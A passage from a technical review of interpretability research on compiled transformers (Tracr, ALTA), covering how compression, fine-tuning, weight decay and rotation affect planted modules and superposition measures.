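After compression the model was still almost 100% accurate, but the average cosine similarity of its layer outputs stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues looked at the outputs entry by entry and traced the mismatch to `target_pos`. The compiled model uses a different dimension for each count, while the compressed model uses only one of those dimensions. They concluded that the compressed model probably represents the target position as a single number. This change lowered the output loss but raised the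 layer-matching loss.

The single number can't be the whole explanation. The second head's scores are products of what it reads at two positions, so the part of the score that depends on a number $t$ is $a\,t$, where the output position fixes $a$. If $a$ is positive, the largest $t$ gets the highest score, and if $a$ is negative, the smallest does. Such a score could find the first and last items of a sorted list but never one in the middle. To find a middle item, the head needs more information about each number. Overlap with the token code could provide it, since the token code contains the number being sorted. Lindner and colleagues inspected the layer outputs but did not report interchange interventions on `target_pos`.

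### Why the compiler's labels no longer apply

The compiler labels each dimension of `target_pos` with one count, so a 1 in the dimension labelled 2 means "two numbers are smaller". The second head's contract would assume this one-hot code, but in the compressed model that assumption is false for most inputs. The old proof therefore no longer explains the model's output on those inputs, even if the output is correct.

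The compiler's labels are also unreliable for grading interpretability tools on the compressed model. If a tool correctly found that one direction carries a number, grading it against the labels would count that finding as an error. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but they also see an opportunity, because researchers could learn from the discrepancies how networks tend to represent a computation.

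A low total loss therefore doesn't show that every variable kept its encoding. It is better to record each variable's error separately, which the labelled entries make possible. An alternative to projection is training that matches the effects of interventions, which Sun and Toneva note was used for a later collection of 86 compiled programs.

### Counting features in compressed models

Bereska and colleagues asked how many features a compressed model holds, and whether it ever holds more than it has dimensions. They compiled programs for reversing and sorting sequences of up to five symbols from a vocabulary of five, then compressed them with a variation on the earlier method. Each read goes through

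$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $W$ is now written the other way round, with one column per original dimension. The ReLU removes negative interference. If an inactive variable would read as $-0.3$ because of overlap with an active one, it now reads as 0. Positive interference of $+0.3$ gets through unchanged. The ReLU also means that $W$ can't simply be multiplied into the neighbouring weights, so the result is no longer an ordinary transformer with fewer dimensions.

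To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Let $z_{i,s}$ be the strength of entry $i$ on sample $s$. Each entry's share of the total activity, and the number of effective features $F$, are

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

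Four entries with equal shares of the activity give $F = 4$. If one entry has 70% and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of dimensions $N$ to get $\psi = F/N$, and define superposition as $\psi > 1$.

In 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features through five neurons, the measure's autoencoder-based estimates of superposition had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values taken directly from the weights. This supports using the measure to compare networks, but the absolute count is less reliable because it can change with the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

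The reversal model started with 45 dimensions and settled at about 12 effective features. The sorting model settled at 10. Transformers of the same shape trained from scratch on these tasks converged to the same counts. As the compiled reversal model shrank towards 12 dimensions, $\psi$ rose from about 0.3 to 1 and then stopped rising. Below 12 dimensions, the number of effective features fell, and performance got worse and eventually collapsed.

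So most of the 45 dimensions were unnecessary, as expected from Tracr's wasteful layout. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the models didn't go beyond $\psi = 1$ because superposition needs sparse features, which are inactive on most inputs, but sequence operations use the same features on every input.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Lindner and colleagues reported superposition in a compressed Tracr model, while Bereska and colleagues reported that compressed Tracr models resist it. But the experiments differ in almost every respect.

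| | Lindner and colleagues | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | frac_prevs; sorting without duplicates | reversal; sorting |
| Reading the stream | linear | linear, then ReLU |
| Weights of output and layer losses | equal | 0.01 and 1 |
| End of training | after 300,000 steps | at 100% accuracy, or after 500 epochs |
| Measure | overlap of planted directions; similarity of layer outputs | effective features in the final layer |

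Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. Lindner and colleagues looked for overlap between planted directions, which can occur even when the model stores no more independent features than it has dimensions. After the MLP layer has run, the ten useful dimensions of frac_prevs hold only eight independent numbers, because `is_x` equals the x entry, and the bos entry and the five position entries always add up to `one`. Some overlap at $d = 8$, such as that between `is_x` and the x entry, may therefore reflect shared information. Bereska and colleagues didn't measure frac_prevs, so these results don't show whether its $\psi$ ever exceeds 1.

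The two papers' explanations are harder to reconcile. Lindner and colleagues attribute the overlapping position codes to sparsity, while Bereska and colleagues attribute the absence of superposition to a lack of sparsity. With five symbols and five positions, each entry of a one-hot code is active about 20% of the time, which is only mildly sparse. Compiling the same programs for a vocabulary of 50 would reduce this to about 2% for each token entry. If Bereska and colleagues are right about the cause, $\psi$ should then be able to rise above 1.

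The loss function may matter as well. In the 2026 post *MSE loss does not generate superposition*, Linda and a co-author argue that squared error does not favor superposition. Their example has two neurons and three features, only one of which is active at a time. One solution stores two features perfectly and ignores the third, so the total squared error is 1 in a third of cases, or 1/3 on average. The other arranges the three features as an equilateral triangle. With the best scaling, the active feature then reads as 2/3 and the other two as $-1/3$, so the total squared error is again $1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/3$. If the loss uses the fourth power of each error instead, ignoring a feature still gives an average loss of 1/3, but the triangle gives only 1/27.

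Both compression studies use squared error to match layers, and Bereska and colleagues give that term most of the weight. The argument doesn't transfer exactly, because it assumes a linear readout, and their ReLU can make superposition worthwhile even under squared error. Repeating the compression with a fourth-power layer loss would show whether the limit at $\psi = 1$ comes from the task or from the training.

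For someone checking planted modules, however, the larger problem is that a feature count doesn't show how a model encodes or computes its variables. Storing a variable with five equally common values as a number instead of a one-hot vector can reduce its contribution from five equally active features to one, so a change like the one in sort_unique would lower $F$ without losing information. The fall from 45 dimensions to 12 features could come from both unused dimensions and re-encoded variables, and the count doesn't show how much each contributes. The match with networks trained from scratch doesn't show that they run the same algorithm either, because different algorithms can need the same number of features. Bereska and colleagues also measured only the final layer, so their counts don't show which layer computed what.

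### A good loss can have another cause

Researchers have misread one compressed network by relying on its loss. In 2025 Braun and colleagues published a toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each function was the ReLU of one input, which was usually zero and otherwise between $-1$ and 1. A network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network had a lower error and seemed to handle all 100 functions alike, which looked like strong evidence that the functions shared neurons.

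*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) found another source for the advantage. The random embedding around the network's residual connection mixed the inputs slightly, so each target contained a little of every other input as well as the intended ReLU. The experimenters expressed this mixing as a matrix and varied its size. There was no advantage without the matrix, and when the matrix was small, the advantage grew almost in proportion to its size. When they switched a network trained with mixing to clean data and continued training, its loss immediately rose to the 0.083 baseline or above.

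The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space where the mixing matrix was strongest. An untrained network built from that matrix alone also beat the baseline, though by a smaller margin. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* showed that the low loss came from exploiting the mixing, though the full mechanism remained unclear.

Networks can learn to share neurons in this way under other conditions. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the residual connection and trained a similar network on the fourth power of the error. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, representing each with a small group of neurons that overlapped with other groups. The earlier failure was therefore specific to its set-up. Telling the two networks apart required examining their mechanisms.

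These toy networks have too few neurons, whereas compressed Tracr models have too few residual stream dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes representational superposition, which stores already computed features in too few dimensions, from computational superposition, in which a layer computes more features than it has neurons. Compressing the residual stream forces representational superposition but leaves the MLP layers with all their neurons, so the doubts about the toy network don't directly undermine the results for frac_prevs.

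The method of removing a suspected alternative source and measuring again does carry over. In frac_prevs, a tester could subtract the token code's share from what the head reads as `is_x`, restore the MLP layer's share to full strength, and see whether the fractions stay correct. In sort_unique, the tester could block the token code from the second head's scores while leaving it available for copying. If sorting then failed for the middle positions, the compressed `target_pos` alone would not be doing the planted one's job.

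## Fine-tuning a compiled model on a new task

In the compression experiments, training could change only the matrix between the layers and the residual stream. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so a planted module can lose its function as well as its location. Jain and colleagues ran the main fine-tuning experiments on compiled models. Their paper focuses on networks that learned their skills through training, and most of the Tracr results are in its appendices.

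"Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks" examines whether fine-tuning builds new computations or adjusts existing ones. It defines a network as having a capability $f$ if a linear classifier can read the value of $f$ from one of its layers, even if no later layer uses it. A wrapper is a function $g$ that fine-tuning adds on top of $f$, so that the network computes $g(f(x))$. The old capability is "strongly relevant" to the new task if $g(f(x))$ is correct on every input the new task allows, and "weakly relevant" if it is correct only on the fine-tuning data.

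### A program that counts one letter

The first compiled program counts the a's in a string. It has three blocks, each with one attention head followed by an MLP, and the program fixes what they do:

1. The first block's MLP marks every a.
2. In the middle block, the head at the second position attends equally to bos and to each marked letter.
3. The middle block's MLP works out the count from the weight on bos, as in sort_unique.
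4. The last block's head copies the count to the output.

Only the second position attends to a, according to the program and the detailed attention map in the appendix, although the paper's main text describes all tokens as doing so. A tester looking for this module should check that position's row of the map.

The new task is to count the b's. The input doesn't specify which letter to count, so when a string has different numbers of a's and b's, the network's output can match only one of the two counts. A model that has fully learned the new task must therefore score close to zero on the old one, whether or not its planted modules have survived.

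In some of the data, the two counts differed by a constant, which allowed a shortcut. One sample string in the paper has six a's and ten b's. If every training string had this difference of four, $f$ would be the old count and $g(n) = n + 4$ would give the new one. The capability would be only weakly relevant, because adding four gives the wrong count for any string with a different difference.

### Preparing sparse weights for training

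Most weights in a compiled model are exactly zero. This made training unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient, especially under optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. To counter this, Jain and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.001 to the compiled weights, which did not reduce accuracy, and trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

Each run lasted 10,000 steps with 96 strings per step. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps to a maximum of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, then fell to about a hundredth of that. The share of training strings with the shortcut ranged from none to all. Every model was then tested separately on strings with the shortcut and strings without it.

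### Counting b with and without the shortcut

The table gives the accuracy on the new task, counting b, at the two extremes of training data.

| Maximum learning rate | Trained without shortcut, tested without | Trained only with shortcut, tested with | Trained only with shortcut, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.7% | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 27.2% | 94.3% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.2% |
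| 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.7% |

When the shortcut was always available, the model used it at every learning rate. Without it, the model had to learn to count b's, and it did so only at the two higher rates. The scores of 27% to 29% at the lower rates probably don't reflect any counting. The number of b's in a random string tends to be close to its average, so a model can often guess it correctly without counting.

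A small share of counterexamples could block the shortcut, depending on the rate. At a rate of 0.01, the model still scored 97.0% on strings without the shortcut when 80% of its training strings had it. When 90% had it, the score fell to 39.3%, even though the model had seen about 96,000 training examples that contradicted the shortcut. At a rate of 0.1, the model scored 100% with the same 90% share. At 0.001, a model trained with the shortcut in only 50% of its strings scored 90.9% on strings with the shortcut and 2.3% on strings without it.

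The attention maps show that after training at 0.01 without the shortcut, the middle head attended to the b's and still attended to the a's, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that the old capability probably survived. Attention to the b's declined as the share of shortcut strings rose, and it almost vanished when all strings had the shortcut. At 0.1 without the shortcut, the old attention pattern broke down, and the model seems to have learned to count b's in another way. When all the data had the shortcut, even a model trained at 0.1 still attended to the a's.

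The head still attends to the a's, but that doesn't mean the old module is unchanged. The compiled head passes on only the weight that bos receives. If the head gave equal attention to bos, every a and every b, the next MLP would read the total number of both letters, which is 16 on the sample string, where the right answer is 10. A model with 98.8% accuracy can't be doing this on most strings. Training must have changed something else, such as how much weight each letter gets, what the head copies from each letter or how the MLP reads the result. Any of these changes could break the original contract even though the attention map still shows the a's.

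The MLP activations are hard to interpret too. Jain and colleagues report that after training at learning rates of 0.01 or 0.001, neurons corresponding to the letter a were active "in a different output channel", and they count this as evidence of survival. The phrase could mean a different channel from the one in the compiled model, in which case the variable has moved and a contract that names the old dimension no longer applies. It could also mean only a different channel from the one for b, in which case the variable may still be where the compiler put it.

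At the two lowest rates without the shortcut, the head kept attending to the a's and never learned to attend to the b's, but the outputs no longer followed the old program. At 0.0001, the network had stopped doing the old task and hadn't learned the new one. On strings without the shortcut, only 10.6% of its answers matched the number of a's and 28.7% matched the number of b's, so about 61% matched neither.

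### Removing the wrapper by deleting one weight

If a model trained on the shortcut really counts the a's and then adds something, removing the addition should bring the old answers back. Jain and colleagues looked for the weights to remove with a standard approximation. For a weight $w$ and the loss $L$ on the old task, setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly

$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

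Removing the weights with the largest positive values of $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ should help the old task most. The method computes all these products once, sets the top few weights to zero and tests the model again without retraining.

In models trained on shortcut data at 0.01 or 0.001, deleting a single weight could raise accuracy at counting a by more than 60 percentage points. There was no such jump at 0.1. There was also none in models trained without the shortcut, as one would expect if they had no wrapper to remove. A histogram in the published version shows that the models still gave a range of answers after the deletion, so it had not merely made them repeat one common count.

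This is the paper's best evidence that a planted computation can survive when a model's outputs change. Choosing which weights to delete can in principle create a behaviour, but choosing one weight out of a million supplies only about 20 bits of information, far too little to build a counter that wasn't already there.

The sparsity of compiled models makes the result easier to interpret. Since the compiler set most weights to zero, deleting a weight that grew during fine-tuning usually restores its compiled value (apart from the added noise). A tester can check this by looking up the weight in the original model. An ordinary trained network has no such reference, and deleting one of its weights may put the network in a state it was never in.

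The deleted weights seem to have been inside the old module, although the term "wrapper" suggests something outside it. The labels in the histogram appear to refer to the value matrix of the middle block's head in the model trained at 0.01, and to the key matrix of the same head in the model trained at 0.001. If so, fine-tuning altered the head that the compiler had planted to count the a's, and a proof would need a new contract for that head, even though most of its work was the same as before.

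### Training the old task back in

Jain and colleagues call their relearning test reverse fine-tuning. They used a lower learning rate for it than for the initial fine-tuning, because recovery through small steps is stronger evidence that the old computation had survived.

After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, the model relearned to count *a* even at 0.0001, a hundredth of the original fine-tuning rate. A control network that had first learned to count *b* and had never counted *a* reached high accuracy only at 0.01, and more slowly. Reverse fine-tuning at 0.01 also worked, but at around 1,000 steps the model performed worse than it did with a rate of 0.001. The paper's explanation is that steps of that size disrupt the surviving parts and force something like retraining.

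The old module didn't come back after fine-tuning at 0.1. The attention maps for the attempts at 0.01 and 0.001 show that the head didn't return to its old pattern in those either. A tester could conclude that the planted head was gone, or at least too badly damaged for gradient descent to repair in the steps allowed. A longer run might still have learned to count the a's, since any large enough trainable network can, but it would have done so by learning a new counter.

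The paper also has a table of accuracies for reverse fine-tuning, but the same column headings appear twice, with no explanation of how the two groups differ. The learning curves and attention maps are therefore better evidence.

### A program that finds a letter by its rank

The second compiled program, called the max identifier, finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, with a counting as the largest letter and z as the smallest. It also has three blocks:

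1. The first block counts, for each letter in the string, how many others come before it in the alphabet. This is the sorting module.
2. The middle block marks the letter for which that count is exactly 4.
3. The last block's head attends to the marked letter and copies it. This is the reading module.

For the string b, d, a, f, h, m, x, p, q, n, the letters a, b, d and f come before h, so the answer is h. The strings contain no repeated letters.

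The new task is to find a letter of a different rank, and this time the old program already computes nearly everything needed. To find the seventh letter, for example, the middle block would only need to look for a count of 6 instead of 4. In the shortcut strings, the new answer was always a fixed number of letters after the old one.

The table shows the results for models that trained without the shortcut.

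| Maximum learning rate | Sorting module, judged by its attention map | New task, strings without shortcut | New task, strings with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | preserved | 91.1% | 82.6% |
| 0.001 | distorted | 28.5% | 20.2% |
| 0.01 | distorted | 52.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | distorted | 99.3% | 34.5% |

Fine-tuning at 0.0001 left the sorting module in place and redirected the reading module to the new letter, which is close to the smallest change that would solve the new task. The attention maps can't show where the change occurred, because the reading head attends to whatever the middle block marks. If the middle block had learned to mark a count of 6, the reading head would attend to a different letter even with its weights unchanged. Swapping the marks between two strings, or comparing the weights of the two blocks with the compiled ones, would show which module had changed.

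The shortcut also had little effect at the low learning rate. When all training strings had it, the max identifier trained at 0.0001 still scored 88.6% on strings without it, compared with 14.0% at 0.001, 14.4% at 0.01 and 37.8% at 0.1. The counter trained at 0.0001 on only shortcut data had scored just 0.2% on the corresponding test. The results probably differ because the compiled counter has no module that counts b, while the max identifier already ranks every letter. Training may well find the proper solution when reusing a planted module takes about as little change as exploiting the shortcut.

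No single learning rate was safe for both programs. A rate of 0.01 left the counter's attention to "a" largely in place, but even 0.001 distorted the max identifier's sorting module. The max identifier may be more fragile because its middle block needs a count of exactly 4, so an error of one in a single letter's count can make it mark the wrong letter or two letters. This explanation is a guess based on the program's structure, and the experiments don't test it.

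### The high score at the highest rate

Jain and colleagues attribute the poor scores on the max identifier to its damaged sorting module, because the reading module can't find the right letter once the sorting module is distorted. This explanation fits the scores at 0.001 and 0.01, but not the 99.3% at 0.1. The attention maps show distortion there too, yet the model did better than the one whose sorting module had survived.

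Large steps may have replaced the planted algorithm with another. The model's failure on strings with the shortcut suggests this. It had trained only on strings without the shortcut, and its accuracy on strings with it was 34.5%. The distance between two letters in the alphabet shouldn't affect a program that ranks all the letters and picks the right one. The model with the intact sorting module lost less than nine points on the same test.

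Other algorithms can solve the task without a separate count for each letter. Because no letter occurs twice, a head could average the whole string's token codes at one position to record which letters are present, and an MLP could work out the answer from that set. The one-layer sorting networks that Weiss and colleagues trained appear to have used a similar method. An MLP of this kind might learn only the sets in its training data and do badly on strings where the old and new answers have an unfamiliar spacing. On those strings, 20.3% of the model's answers were the old answer, so some of the errors came from confusing the two ranks.

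Alternatively, the sorting module may have survived in a form that its attention map doesn't show. Training could have moved the comparison of letters to another head, or changed the original head's value matrix to compensate for the new attention pattern. The large drop in accuracy on shortcut strings would then be harder to explain, though a damaged ranking might fail mainly on certain spacings.

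An intervention could distinguish the two explanations. A tester could replace the sorting module's count for one letter with the count from another string, using distributed alignment search to locate the count if it had moved. The output should change as the program predicts if the ranking survived, but the swap should have no consistent effect if the model works from the set of letters. Until someone runs this test, it is safer not to treat the 99.3% accuracy as evidence of whether the planted sort is still there.

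The counter fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.1 has a milder form of the same problem. It reached 100% on the new task, but its old attention pattern was gone and reverse fine-tuning couldn't restore it. In both programs, the highest learning rate gave the best scores on data like the training data and left the least sign of the planted modules. Choosing a learning rate by validation accuracy alone would therefore tend to select the models in which those modules are hardest to find.

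### Networks that learned to count

Compiled models start with only one way of doing a task. To test whether wrappers also form in networks that learned their skills, Jain and colleagues trained a transformer of about three million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar. It learned five tasks, including counting a, b or c, with a marker in the input indicating which. By varying how often the training examples involved counting b, they controlled how well the network counted b before fine-tuning.

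Linear classifiers could still read the count of a's from most of the fine-tuned networks. The exceptions were networks that had little earlier practice at counting b's and were fine-tuned at the higher of the paper's two main learning rates. Another version of fine-tuning was meant to remove the old skill by teaching the network to answer with the number of b's when the input asked for a's. The count of a's was still readable after this training, and reverse fine-tuning recovered the skill about as quickly as it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

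Planting the right module may not keep a network from learning a shortcut. Two of the networks could already count b with 99.9% accuracy before fine-tuning. In one, 10% of the counting examples had been about b, and in the other 30%. Both were then fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate on data in which the shortcut always worked. Their accuracy on strings without the shortcut was still above 99% after 1,000 steps, but after 10,000 steps it had fallen to 30.5% and 73.9%. The correct computation slowed the drift towards the shortcut but did not prevent it, because both gave the right answers on the fine-tuning data.

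The paper's most realistic test used language models of 91 million parameters that wrote children's stories. Fine-tuning taught them to stop including plot twists, and reverse fine-tuning then taught them to include twists again. In one comparison, a fine-tuned model and a control trained without any twists both included them in 12% of their stories before reverse fine-tuning. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model had reached 56% and the control 31%. By 3,000 steps, the control was slightly ahead, at 81% to 75%. The fine-tuned model's faster early gain suggests that something useful had survived the original fine-tuning.

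Later studies of ordinary language models also report that circuits persist. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) found an inherited route in a security-trained model, though its late heads had been reweighted. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found the same five pattern-copying heads after further training on a similar corpus.

### Gaps in the evidence

The evidence from compiled models comes from two programs, each of which fits into three blocks with one attention head per block. The results are single accuracy figures without error ranges, and the attention maps cover only a few example strings. Two rows of the counter's results, for different learning rates and different shares of shortcut data, agree in all four figures, which may be a copying error. As Lindner and colleagues point out, nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model with Tracr, so even many more experiments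 of this kind would leave full language models untested. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead starts with a pretrained language model and trains it to reproduce the internal representations of a compiled one.

The added noise makes the compiled zeros nonzero before fine-tuning starts, so a module is no longer guaranteed to add nothing to other variables' dimensions. The model's accuracy didn't suffer, but a contract with a strict bound could already fail. To see what fine-tuning changed, a tester should therefore compare the final model with the noisy starting model as well as with the compiler's output. Training a copy without the noise, at a learning rate low enough to avoid gradient spikes, would show whether the noise affects which modules survive.

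The largest gap is that Jain and colleagues ran no interchange interventions. They judged the state of the compiled modules mainly from attention maps, and also from MLP activations, pruning and relearning. They used linear classifiers only on the trained networks.

To run such an intervention on the counter trained on the shortcut, the tester would take a string with six a's and replace the mark on one of them with the mark from a string that has a different letter in that position. The old program would then count five. If the fine-tuned model still counts the a's and adds four, its answer should drop from ten to nine. If the answer stays at ten, the model no longer relies on that mark, even if the head still attends strongly to the letter. The same swap should not change the answer of the model trained at 0.01 without the shortcut, because the number of b's doesn't depend on the number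 of a's. If the answer did change, the leftover attention to a would be interfering with the new count, and it could account for some of the 1.2% of strings that the model gets wrong.

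## Predicting which modules further training will change

The learning rate affected how well both compiled programs survived fine-tuning, but it is the same for the whole network, so it can't explain why one module changes while another doesn't. Which modules change depends on the loss, the optimiser and the training data, all of which a tester can inspect before training begins.

### Tasks the model already solves

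Gradient descent moves a weight only if the loss has a gradient there. With squared error, the gradient for a weight $w$ on one example is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big(f(x)-y\big)^2 = 2\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w},$$

which is zero when the output $f(x)$ equals the target $y$. If frac_prevs kept training on its own task with this loss, its weights would barely move.

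Training with cross-entropy can change a compiled model even if the model never makes a mistake. A compiled model with a categorical output usually ends with a 1 in the entry for the right answer and 0 in the others. If there are two possible answers, softmax turns this into a probability of 73% for the right one, so the loss is 0.31. Training can lower the loss by making the 1 larger, which changes the last planted module.

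Sharp attention gives a module some protection from further training. If a head gives a token the weight $A_j$, the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's score is $A_j(1-A_j)$. In frac_prevs an unselected token has a weight of at most about $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so training gets almost no signal about the effect of attending to it. But the selected tokens' scores do have gradients, and all the scores come from one matrix, $W_{QK}$, so updating it can also change the unselected tokens' scores. The compiled counter still learned to attend to a second letter at a learning rate of 0.01.

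Small gradients protect a module less under Adam, a common optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so a weight with a tiny but steady gradient moves about as far per step as any other.

### Weight decay

Weight decay, in its usual form, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, a weight without a gradient falls to $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of its original size after $T$ steps. At $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight halves about every 6,900 steps. A planted module that the new task never uses will therefore shrink toward zero, even though no training example penalizes it.

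Weight decay can also change how a module in use encodes its variables. Suppose one layer writes a variable with a weight of 1 and the next reads it with a weight of 100. Only the product of the weights affects the output, so weights of 10 and 10 would give the same result, and their squares add up to 200 instead of 10,001. Training with weight decay tends to move towards the balanced pair. The variable would then hold 10 where the compiler put 1, and a contract that requires a 1 would fail.

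### A rotation that the loss can't detect

Take two dimensions of frac_prevs, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. At the last token of x, a, c, x they hold $h = (1,\ 0.5)$. Now rotate them by 30°:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.866 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.866 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad hR = (0.616,\ 0.933).$$

A layer that still reads the first coordinate as `is_x` gets 0.616 instead of 1. But if the reading direction also turns, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.866, 0.5)$, the layer gets $0.616 \times 0.866 + 0.933 \times 0.5 = 1$.

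The whole residual stream can be rotated in the same way. If every matrix $W$ that writes to it becomes $WR$ and every matrix $W$ that reads from it becomes $R^{\top}W$, every layer receives what it received before, because $RR^{\top}$ is the identity. The outputs are then the same for every input, so the loss is equal at every angle and minimizing it doesn't keep a variable on its axis. Ordinary weight decay doesn't either, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. A penalty on absolute values would help, since the entries of $(1, 0)$ add up to 1 and those of $(0.866, 0.5)$ add up to 1.37.

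Training won't necessarily rotate the model. The loss is flat along a rotation, so its gradient has no component in that direction, even on a single batch. Any rotation has to come from the finite step size, Adam's separate scaling of each weight, or a new task that requires using the space differently. If only one module rotates and the components that read from it don't, the loss goes up. The argument only rules out a force that would bring the variables back once they have drifted.

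Hidden neurons inside an MLP layer are better landmarks. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would generally change the output.

Many language models also use RMSNorm, a form of layer normalization that divides each vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Rotation doesn't affect the division, but it interferes with the multiplication unless the factors are equal. For this reason, Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, put the added variables on their own axes when writing arithmetic circuits directly into pretrained language models. Moving the factors into the next weight matrix, however, makes rotation possible again.

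### Minimal programs in ALTA

For MLP layers there is a mathematical analysis of which compiled weights the training data hold in place. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, introduced a language and compiler similar to RASP and Tracr, in which each MLP layer is a list of rules. One of their programs finds the parity of a string of 0s and 1s, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. It moves along the string one position per layer, and one of its rules is:

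- If `done` is 0, `done_left` is 1, `parity_left` is 1 and `parity` is 0, set `parity` to 1.

The names ending in "left" refer to the left neighbour's values. The compiler gives each rule one hidden neuron, which counts how many of the rule's conditions hold, subtracts 3 (one less than the number of conditions) and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The neuron is therefore 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Its output weights subtract 1 from the dimension for the old value and add 1 to the dimension for the new one.

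A set of rules is minimal on a dataset if removing any rule, or any single condition of a rule, would change the output on at least one example. An "example" here is a set of variable values that reaches the MLP layer, at any position and in any layer, when the program runs on the training inputs.

The theorems concern the loss

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \sum_n \big\lVert f(\theta, z_n) - f(\hat\theta, z_n)\big\rVert_1 ,$$

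where $\hat\theta$ stands for the compiled weights, $z_n$ for the $n$-th example and $\alpha$ for the strength of a penalty on the weights' absolute values. If the rules are minimal and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the compiled weights are a strict coordinate-wise local minimum, which means that a small change to any single weight, in either direction, raises the loss. The reason is that a weight some example depends on costs at least $|\varepsilon|$ in accuracy when it moves by $\varepsilon$, while the penalty can fall by only $\alpha|\varepsilon|$. Weights of zero stay put because moving them only adds to the penalty, unless it also adds errors.

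A second theorem covers rules that are not minimal. If a rule never fires on the data, its output weights have no effect on the errors, so only the penalty acts on them and they shrink. In frac_prevs, for example, if the training data contained no x, the output weights of the rule that writes `is_x` would shrink.

The theorem makes the same claim for a redundant condition, but the proof has a gap in that case. Suppose a rule requires $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, and $u$ is 1 in all the data. Lowering only the weight for $u$ makes the neuron's activation too weak when the rule should fire, so the loss rises. The loss falls only if the weight for $u$ and the neuron's bias shrink together. Training can therefore still remove the condition, but checking one weight at a time won't show this.

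### Testing minimality on parity

Shaw and colleagues compared three parity programs. They trained new MLP layers to reproduce each program's values on strings of up to 20 digits, compiled the remaining weights, and tested the models on strings of up to 40. All three scored 100% on the shorter strings.

| Program | Strings longer than 20 | Strings with more than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, relative positions | 100% | 100% |
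| Step by step, absolute positions | 52% | 51% |
| Count the 1s, then look up odd or even | 78% | 50% |

The minimal versions of the programs behaved in the same way. Short strings exercise all seven rules of the first program, but they contain no positions after the 20th, which the second program needs, or counts above 20, which the third needs. So minimality correctly predicted which parts the data would determine. But because these MLP layers were new, the experiment doesn't show how quickly a compiled model would lose a rule that the data doesn't determine.

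In a later paper, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) initialised a trainable transformer for parity with weights compiled by ALTA. It scored 100% on strings of 21 to 40 digits. Randomly initialised models reached 56.4% with ordinary training and 60.4% with an objective that also rewards simple weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues used the compiled weights to show that this objective has a good solution, so the result is only weak evidence that planted rules withstand training.

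### What the theorems leave out

The loss compares the MLP layer's output with the compiled layer's output, dimension by dimension. A rotated residual stream would give a high loss, so this loss fixes the encoding in advance. The loss in ordinary fine-tuning depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't keep the encoding from changing.

Testing one weight at a time can also miss improvements that come from changing several weights together. The parity rule above has four input weights of 1, a bias of $-3$ and two output weights of size 1, which contribute 9 to the penalty. Multiplying the input weights and bias by 0.9 and dividing the output weights by 0.9 leaves the layer's output the same on every example, but lowers the penalty to $7 \times 0.9 + 2/0.9 \approx 8.5$. The compiled weights are therefore not a local minimum, even when the rules are minimal. This change preserves any contract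 about the layer's output, but it can break one about its hidden neurons.

The loss also sums over examples, whereas most training averages over them. With averaging, a rule that fires on one example in 10,000 survives only if the penalty strength is below 1/10,000, so rare rules disappear first.

The theorems apply only to MLP weights and categorical variables, not to attention heads or numerical variables such as `frac_prevs`. They also do not show that training will find the compiled solution from a different starting point, or return to it after a large step.

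### What happens to circuits that networks learned

There are few experiments on compiled models, so this section also considers studies of structures that networks learned through training. In these studies, a circuit is the part of a network that does a particular task. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the connections through which one node's output reaches another.

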